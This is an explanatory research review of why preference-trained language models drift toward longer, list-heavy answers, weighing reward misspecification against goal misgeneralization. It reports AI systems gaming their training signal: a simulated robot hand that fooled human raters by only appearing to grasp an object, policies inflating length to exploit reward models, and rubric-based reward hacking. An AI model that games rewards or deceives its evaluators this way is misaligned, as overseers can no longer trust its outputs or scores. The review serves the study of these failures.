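# Length, formatting and hedging biases in preference-trained language models: misgeneralized goals or misspecified rewards?

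## What is a maze-corner proxy, and how does it differ from a faulty reward?

Preference training is one of the later stages in making a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers then train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Models trained this way tend to write longer answers, use more lists and bold text, and sound more or less certain than before, whether or not these changes improve the answers.

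These biases have two competing explanations. In *reward misspecification*, the reward (the numerical score that training increases) favors the unwanted behavior. In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct, but the model learns to pursue a *proxy*, a feature that accompanied the goal in training, and keeps pursuing it in new situations where the two no longer occur together. The standard demonstrations of goal misgeneralization come from small video games, and how far they apply to language models depends on the details of the case.

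### The mouse and the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play simple games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and shifts toward those that earn more reward. In one game, Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The software draws a new maze for every level and normally puts the cheese at a random spot. In the Maze I experiment, the researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese at a random spot. The agent had learned to solve mazes, but it used that skill to reach the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

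The reward was correct, since the mouse earned it in every training level for reaching the cheese, not the corner. But while the cheese was in the corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" required the same moves and earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the intended goal over the proxy.

CoinRun repeats the idea in a side-scrolling game. The character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran to the end of the level without collecting it.

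A character that runs right will pick up many coins by accident, so it takes care to measure how far the agent ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment and found that the agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%. They think the small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava. They also show a level in which the agent jumps up and down against the right wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

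A little variety in training can greatly reduce this problem, but the amount needed differs between environments. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin in the test. In the maze, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze game in which the corner proxy persisted until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. In a similar game, where the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay, moving the cheese off the dish in 1% of the levels was enough.

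Abdel Sadek and colleagues also give a reason why a small share of *distinguishing* levels, where an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short on the real goal, can fail to teach that goal. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always heads for the corner then averages at most α less reward than a perfect agent. Training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a pure corner-seeker. The theorem shows only that this can happen and does not establish how often.

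It also assumes that the reward is right in the distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that real rewards may be wrong in these rare cases. For length in language models, the distinguishing cases are pairs of answers in which the longer one is worse, and someone has to notice that it is worse and label the pair correctly.

Another CoinRun result is relevant to language models because it involves two learned parts that fail differently. The agent consists of an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and whose estimates guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, roughly "be at the end wall".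 The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that followed its critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, but this one walked through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. The actor had learned to "move right", which the researchers call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

Preference training also uses a learned evaluator to train a learned actor, so the two can again have different faults. But the critic in CoinRun only predicts a reward that the game assigns correctly, whereas the learned evaluator in preference training produces the reward.

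### Why a proxy can win

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions without which this kind of failure cannot arise:

- The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to pick up skills that carry over. An agent that has only memorized a string of moves will flounder in a new level, and will not march capably to the wrong place.
- Some proxy must exist that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the test.

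Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they don't help much in predicting when trouble will occur. That also depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one solution when several fit the data. Inductive bias showed up in another maze experiment, where the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, although training had given it no reason to put color before shape.

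They expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the goal when the proxy is easier to learn, and they give two reasons why it might be. Its features may be simpler or otherwise easier for the network to pick up. Or the proxy may be *denser*, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the goal and gets more frequent feedback on it. Their example of a denser proxy comes from Keys and Chests, a game in which the agent collects keys but earns reward only for opening chests. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so a policy of collecting every key did very well. In testing, keys outnumbered chests two to one. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

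Length seems like a strong candidate for a proxy that a model might learn, because every answer has a length, and it is much easier to detect that an answer is long than to check whether it is right. This doesn't establish which model learns the proxy or whether the reward was correct.

### Telling the two failures apart

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the system's unintended behavior scores on the reward it was trained on. The score is high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralized, because in the second case the system is pursuing something else. This test is easy to apply in CoinRun, where the reward is a line of code that anyone can run on any level, and it returns zero for an agent that runs past the coin.

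The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues requires the behavior to look goal-directed as well as score low, since an agent that blunders into walls also scores low. The test compares two probabilities for a given path through the game. The first is the chance of seeing that path from an agent pursuing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The second is the chance of seeing it under simple rules that map what is in front of the agent to a move, averaged over many such rules. If the first is higher and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. On a small grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being agent-like. For paths built to mimic a memorized route, with random steps wherever the route gave no guidance, the probability was about 0.07. Langosco and colleagues admit that the computation quickly becomes infeasible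 in anything larger, so in practice people judge by eye.

Shah and colleagues give a looser definition that covers any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. They looked for examples that meet three criteria:

- *Misgeneralization*: the system behaves well in training and badly, without further training, in the new setting.
- *Robust capabilities*: it visibly keeps its skills there.
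- *Attributable goal*: there is some non-trivial task that its behavior in the new setting accomplishes nearly perfectly.

A goal, in this sense, is a task that the system's behavior performs well. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire anything. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be *capable* of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally define as being able to learn it there with a little tuning. Otherwise, the failure is due to a lack of skill.

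In one of their cases, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown quantities, and in each dialogue the model asked for the missing values and then gave the result. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given one with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering. The samples were all correct, but none covered the case in which asking is pointless. This is about as close to the maze corner as a language model gets, and it arose from ten examples in a prompt, with no reward involved.

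The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotics example of the opposite failure, in which unwanted behavior scores high because the reward is wrong. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using the approval of people who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, where it looked as though it was grasping. The viewers could not tell the difference, so they approved.

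### From preference pairs to a policy

The robotic hand learned by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which is also the classic way to train chat models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics. Developers start with a language model trained to imitate good example answers. They then adjust a copy of it, called the *policy*, and keep the original unchanged for comparison.

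Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The answer labeled better is a polite draft with an explanation, while the other advises the student to just say they were busy.

A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these pairs to give any answer a score r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula. It follows from a simple picture of the labeler, who perceives each answer's score with some random noise added and picks whichever seems higher. If the noise follows a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability that answer A beats answer B is

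P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how often each one wins.

Training the reward model means choosing its scores so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. Developers minimize the average, over all pairs, of

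−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The formula doesn't account for why an answer won, so any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss, whether or not it makes answers better. In a hypothetical case where the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs and the reward model can use only length, the loss is smallest when the model scores the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Next, developers train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They can do this with proximal policy optimization, the same algorithm that trained the maze mouse. The quantity to maximize is

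average of r − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. The *KL penalty* keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a larger β keeps it closer. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

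Suppose the starting model in the invented case is equally likely to write a long answer or a short one, and the long answer's reward is higher by 0.41. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the long answer 60% of the time, in line with the labels. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy writes the long answer 98% of the time. This policy favors long answers much more than the labels do, yet it has solved its optimization problem exactly. So a habit much stronger than anything in the labels is not, by itself, evidence that the policy has generalized badly.

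Many developers instead use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express an answer's reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss lets developers train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

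### Which link is the reward?

In CoinRun the reward belongs to the game. In RLHF the reward model fills that place, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a chapter of an online textbook, and developers learn it from people's preferences. The single reward of the maze therefore becomes a chain of four links:

wanted quality → labels → learned reward → policy

Each arrow can fail. Casper and colleagues similarly divide the problems of RLHF into problems with human feedback, the reward model and the policy. The robotic hand is a failure of the first arrow, because people approved of something they did not want. The last arrow would fail if the policy pursued something other than a high learned reward, and the mouse in the maze is this kind of failure.

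The middle arrow has no counterpart in the maze. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a toy program that books flights. Alice prefers cheap flights, dislikes flying at night, and dislikes stopovers most of all. The program watches her choose twice, and both times she picks the non-stop flight, which happens to be at night and not the cheapest. Her choices reflect her preferences, but they also fit a reward that favors expensive night flights and penalizes stopovers heavily enough. The program happens to learn that reward, and it books the worst flight on the next list.

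The same thing can happen to a reward model. In *reward-model misgeneralization*, the labels are sound on the training pairs, but the reward model learns a proxy from them and applies it to new answers. This can easily happen in RLHF because people label only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and answers, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) emphasizes, and the policy depends on the reward model being right about the rest. The reward model must also compress helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one number, a difficulty that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* raises.

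If a policy pads its answers with words that add nothing, whether those answers score high or low on "the reward" depends on which link that term refers to.

| Link taken as the reward | How the padded answer scores | What the test then says |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | High | Misspecification: the policy is doing what it was scored on |
| Learned reward | Low | Goal misgeneralization by the policy, as in the maze |
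| Labels people would give | High | Misspecification: the labelers themselves favor padding |
| Labels people would give | Low | Misgeneralization, though the reward model may be what misgeneralized |
| Wanted quality | Low, by assumption | Misgeneralization, whatever the cause |

If the reward model scores a padded answer highly but careful labelers would reject it, the first and fourth rows both apply, so two people can agree on every fact about the answer and still disagree about what to call it.

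The most literal reading treats the reward model's score as the reward, since the policy was trained to increase that score. Lambert reads over-optimization this way in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. When a policy trains too hard against a reward model, its scores rise, even on held-out data, while users are no better off. Lambert calls this a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That seems right for the policy, but it doesn't explain how the measurement came to be wrong. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from sound labels has failed to generalize, much as the flight program did.

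The test is useless if we treat the quality people wanted as the reward, because every unwanted behavior scores low on that quality, and even the robotic hand would count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues avoid this by separating the *ideal objective*, which the designers have in mind, from the *design objective*, which they use to build the system. Misspecification is a gap between these two objectives, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design objective and the system's behavior. In a game, the design objective is the reward code. In RLHF, it could be either the labels or the learned reward, and the definition doesn't specify which.

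That difficulty shows in a case that Shah and colleagues list only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If its training questions were mostly innocent, "give an informative answer" was a proxy that had always earned correct approval, and the advice is a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model did what it was taught to do. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labels on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

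The maze also differs in when the bad behavior appears, which the scores do not capture. The mouse behaved perfectly until the researchers moved the cheese. A policy that pads its answers may do so on the training prompts throughout training, and collect a high learned reward each time. The habit then needs no *distribution shift* (a difference between the cases the policy trained on and those it met later) to appear. Judged by the wanted quality, such a policy already behaves badly in training, so it does not meet Shah and colleagues' requirement of good behavior there. The reward model does face a shift, because it learned from answers that people had labeled and then had to score whatever the changing policy produced. In this respect the reward model, if anything, seems to resemble the mouse more than the policy does.

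In DPO, the learned reward is a function of the policy itself, and an answer scores high exactly when training has made it more likely relative to the other answers. Any habit the policy has acquired will therefore count as well rewarded, so we can't use the learned reward to tell a misgeneralized goal from a faulty reward. An independent standard would have to come from the preference labels.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on the AI safety forums, proposes asking what caused a behavior instead of what reward it would have received in the test. No training takes place in the test, so that reward cannot have shaped the behavior. The behavior came from the rewards given in training and the inductive biases that turned them into a policy, and one can ask which of the two was mainly responsible. This approach suits language models better because it directs attention to pairs that people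 actually labeled. It will not always identify a single cause, since labels may slightly favor long answers while the reward model exaggerates that preference.

Anyone with access to the reward model can test whether it rewards padding by scoring padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. Finding out whether the labels are at fault takes more work. Someone has to check the training pairs to see how often the longer answer won without being better, or pay people to judge new pairs that differ only in length.

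## How much of the gain from preference training is just length?

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models write longer answers after RLHF. Most treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from RLHF came from the extra length. In one of their three settings, the extra length accounted for almost all of the increase in reward.

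### Three datasets and one small model

Singhal and colleagues used three collections of preference pairs, with labels from very different sources:

- *WebGPT* has 19,600 examples of long answers to general questions, with labels from people who compared them.
- *Stack* has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
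- *RLCD* has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that a language model wrote. For one reply in each pair, the instructions included a phrase such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that reply counts as the worse one.

For each dataset they trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on Llama-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured length in *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. On test questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The software cut answers off at roughly 256 tokens, so answers on Stack had little room to grow further.

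Two WebGPT questions show that some of the longer answers are padded and some are also better. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy gave seven sentences that brought in discomfort, fear of injury and medical conditions, and concluded that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent a paragraph on the other options.

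### Comparing answers of equal length

The reward models gave longer answers higher scores, so a policy could raise its reward just by writing more. To measure how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into 20-token length buckets and compared the starting model with the trained policy within each bucket.

Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0 on average and answers of about 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%, the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The gain within each length bucket is zero, so length accounts for the whole increase.

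The real calculation averages the gains inside the buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and divides the result by the overall gain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Overall gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
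| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The figure for Stack is probably higher because its answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

The method is weak on WebGPT and Stack, where training changed answer lengths so much that few buckets held answers from both models to compare. The researchers trained a second set of policies with the KL penalty three times as strong, so that the lengths would overlap more. With these policies, the share of the gain not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The exact 2% figure is therefore not very reliable, but the results still support the conclusion that length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

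The buckets also can't separate length from whatever comes with it. If the correct answer about the magnet scored no higher than other answers of its length, its whole gain would be attributed to length, even though the answer had gone from wrong to right. A low non-length share means that the policy found little besides length that raised the reward model's score, but the added text may still have been useful to a reader.

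### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the learned reward and trained policies on length alone. The reward for an answer was

1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, one of 156 tokens earned the maximum of 1, and the reward fell again beyond that. Nothing in this formula depends on what the answer says.

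AlpacaFarm's 12 simulated annotators, which are OpenAI language models with various prompts, judged the results by choosing between two answers. Each cell in the table below gives the share of comparisons the method won against the starting model, followed by the average length of the method's answers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58%, 230 tokens | 58%, 257 tokens | 63%, 94 tokens |
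| PPO with the length reward | 56%, 118 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 tokens | 58%, 248 tokens | 51%, 163 tokens |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48%, 141 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

The length reward nearly matched the learned reward on WebGPT and slightly exceeded it on the other two. These judges detected almost no benefit from using the preference labels instead of length alone.

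A preference for long answers among the judges could explain all the wins on Stack, but not those on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues warn that their judges may have this preference, and on Stack all four methods gave answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens on average and lost slightly more often than it won. The policy trained for length won 56% of the time with only 118 tokens, so the training must have changed something besides length.

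Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty makes the policy add content when it is rewarded for length. Repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, but the starting model rarely repeats itself, so a policy that must stay close to it has to find more to describe. Runs without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD gave longer answers but won less often, which supports this explanation. So although this experiment rewarded only length, "just length" does not quite describe what the policy learned.

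### Why the reward model gets the blame

The growth could have come from the policy's training, the reward model or the preference labels. Singhal and colleagues changed each in turn.

They tried four changes to the policy's training: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a deduction for length, and leaving overlong answers out of the updates. On WebGPT, the three that worked reduced the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. In every successful run, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, which averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT. The reward was always lower than in standard training, and in several runs it didn't rise at all. The policy may have had little else to improve when it was discouraged from writing longer answers.

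An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to a proper control. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's data about which answers are harmless. Its scores went down slightly as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO with this reward model did not lengthen the answers. So PPO doesn't produce long answers by itself, at least in this setup, and needs a reward that favors them. (DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets.)

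The remaining possible causes are the labels and the reward model, which the next table compares. The correlations are calculated within sets of eight answers to the same prompt and then averaged, so they aren't affected by some questions needing longer answers than others.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Test pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
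| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

In the labels, longer answers win only modestly more often than shorter ones, while the learned rewards correlate strongly with length. These measures are on different scales, but we can roughly convert between them by assuming that differences in quality and differences in length follow a joint normal distribution. The longer answer would then win a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of the pairs, where ρ is the correlation between quality and length. The percentages in the first row correspond to correlations of about 0.18, 0.30 and 0.40, well below those of the reward models. Noisy labels could explain part of the gap, because if people sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake, their choices will track length less closely than real quality does.

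The reward model trained on WebGPT follows length the most, even though WebGPT's labels favor length the least. It is also the least accurate at predicting labels. A reward model that can't learn what makes an answer better seems to rely on length instead, the one feature it can easily detect.

Singhal and colleagues found more direct evidence by following individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For each pair they recorded the model's *confidence*, the score of the winning answer minus the score of the losing one:

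confidence = r(winner) − r(loser).

A large positive number means the model is confidently right, and a large negative number means it is confidently wrong. For most pairs the number stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and counted how often the label favored the longer answer in each group. The more confident the model was in the right answer, the more often that answer was the longer one. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer above the shorter one that the label favored.

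The reward model's confident correct predictions are weak evidence that it relies on length, since a good reward model would also be right about many long answers. Its confident errors are stronger evidence, because it was trained repeatedly on those pairs, with labels that contradicted the length rule, and still applied the rule.

This makes the mouse in the maze a poor analogy for the reward model. The mouse saw no exceptions to its rule in training, and in CoinRun exceptions in just 2% of the levels made a large difference. Here the shorter answer won in 37% to 44% of the pairs, so the training data contained plenty of evidence against "longer is better". The reward model relied on length anyway and made mistakes on the training pairs themselves, whereas the mouse earned full reward in training. The reward model's failure is closer to not learning the task than to learning it and then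 generalizing badly.

Balancing the data gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length, then trained new reward models:

- On Stack, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and the judges preferred its answers to those of the standard policy 57% of the time.
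- On WebGPT, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model now agreed with only 52.6% of the test labels, barely more than a coin toss.
- On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

So the labels' slight preference for longer answers does seem to have caused the problem on Stack, where the reward model had other features to learn once length stopped helping. On WebGPT it had learned little besides length, and on RLCD the length bias returned in some other way. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the bias and that preference data can easily bias it toward length. The policy seems to have been competent at learning to produce what the reward model rewarded.

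### Newer reward models can dislike long answers

Llama-7B is small and old by 2026 standards, and developers now build preference datasets with length bias in mind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this has solved the problem. They compared a 2023 reward model based on the DeBERTa network with four newer ones that rank at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

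The test uses grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, about 171 and 184 words on average. It then wrote a longer version of the correct solution, about 477 words. The reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model that ignored length would succeed equally often with the short and long versions.

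| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, and it mostly chose the longer answer. The WebGPT reward model also relied on length where it had learned little else.

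The four newer models have the opposite bias and score wordy answers too low. They can recognize a correct solution, but their success rate drops by 8 to 25 percentage points when the solution is wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wordy correct solution below a concise wrong one 44% of the time. A small deduction for padding would be reasonable, since most readers would prefer the short version, but this deduction is far too large. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers.

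However, the newer models' rewards did rise with length on RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts with better and worse answers. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, some of which deserve long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same everyday request, the newer models' correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13.

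Those correlations are much lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, but the two tests used different prompts and different models to write the answers. Even DeBERTa's correlation was only 0.17 in the newer test, so the change of test probably accounts for much of the drop.

Results for policies trained on the newer reward models are also mixed. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two models on open-ended prompts with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and no length control. Average output grew from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash, an increase of about 10% for each, compared with 130% on WebGPT. But these totals include the models' reasoning before they answer, so the length of the answers themselves could have changed more.

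The judged quality of these models rose from 20 to 32 points for Qwen3-4B and from 43 to 60 for GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged over three benchmarks. A version of the training that favored shorter answers among the good ones kept nearly all of that gain, with outputs shorter than the starting models'. Extra length therefore clearly did not cause most of the improvement here. The gains came from hard prompts and creative writing, while scores for following precise instructions fell.

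Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) still treat runaway length as a problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, they warn that policies trained by RLHF can exploit a reward model's bias toward verbosity, and that their answers can then grow explosively longer. How much length a policy gains seems to depend on the reward model and training method, so no single number describes RLHF in general.

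### Length without preference labels

Longer answers have causes other than preference labels. Li and colleagues distinguish a reward model's bias toward verbosity from the growth in length when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, where a model may reason at great length for a slightly better chance of being right. Two other causes are easy to confuse with biased preferences because the resulting answers look much the same to a reader.

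#### Rubrics that count what is there

Developers increasingly replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". Another language model, the verifier, checks the answer against each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the good features present and the faults avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified almost 13,000 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might ramble or mislead.

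The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a strong verifier, and its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of content-rewarding criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate at which it avoided faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading language models then judged the answers. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

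Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to satisfy more of the criteria that reward content (a correlation of 0.53), while length was unrelated to avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. They did not retrain the policy on rubrics that give faults more weight, which would be the natural test of their explanation.

If they are right, this is a very pure case of reward misspecification. A better verifier reduced the damage but didn't remove it, because even perfect checking would reward the wrong mix of qualities. There are no labels from which a reward model could learn the wrong thing, and the policy scores well on exactly the qualities the rubric rewards.

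#### A division in the loss

The other cause lies in the formula that turns rewards into updates. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO, samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

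Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens receives a larger reward.

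Liu and colleagues ran experiments with no preference labels or reward model. The reward was 1 if a math answer was correct and 0 if not. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out both divisions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and made incorrect answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Some growth remained in both versions while the reward was climbing, so the division explains only the excess growth.

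Two other results fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and incorrect answers gives longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as we would expect if lenient treatment of long errors causes the extra length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's division.

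The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO because the pushes from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect, in the opposite direction, in GSPO, a related algorithm. GSPO ignores many more tokens in each update, so correct answers dominate, and the division then favors short correct answers. Weng and colleagues used GSPO, so the algorithm, as well as the newer reward model, may partly explain the modest growth in their experiment.

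*Cliff* (2026) goes further and argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are already longer than the incorrect ones. GRPO would then only be amplifying a real link between length and correctness. However, the derivation seems to give every token in a group the same weight, which would leave out the division that Liu and colleagues object to. If so, the two analyses describe different versions of GRPO and don't contradict each other.

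Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used for their policies, so some of the growth in length they measured in 2023 may have come from the code. The code is unlikely to have caused much of it, since their harmlessness policy used the same training method and its answers did not get longer.

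## Do lists, bold text and emojis spread in the same way?

A policy can change the format of its answers without gaining any knowledge of the subject. It can add bold text to its answer to almost any prompt just by putting asterisks around a few phrases. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Lists to Emojis* that a policy optimized for reward can therefore exploit format much more easily than quality.

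The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose 27% of the starting model's answers contain a list, and training raises the share to 56% without changing anything else. For a yes-or-no feature whose share goes from p to q, the KL divergence is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

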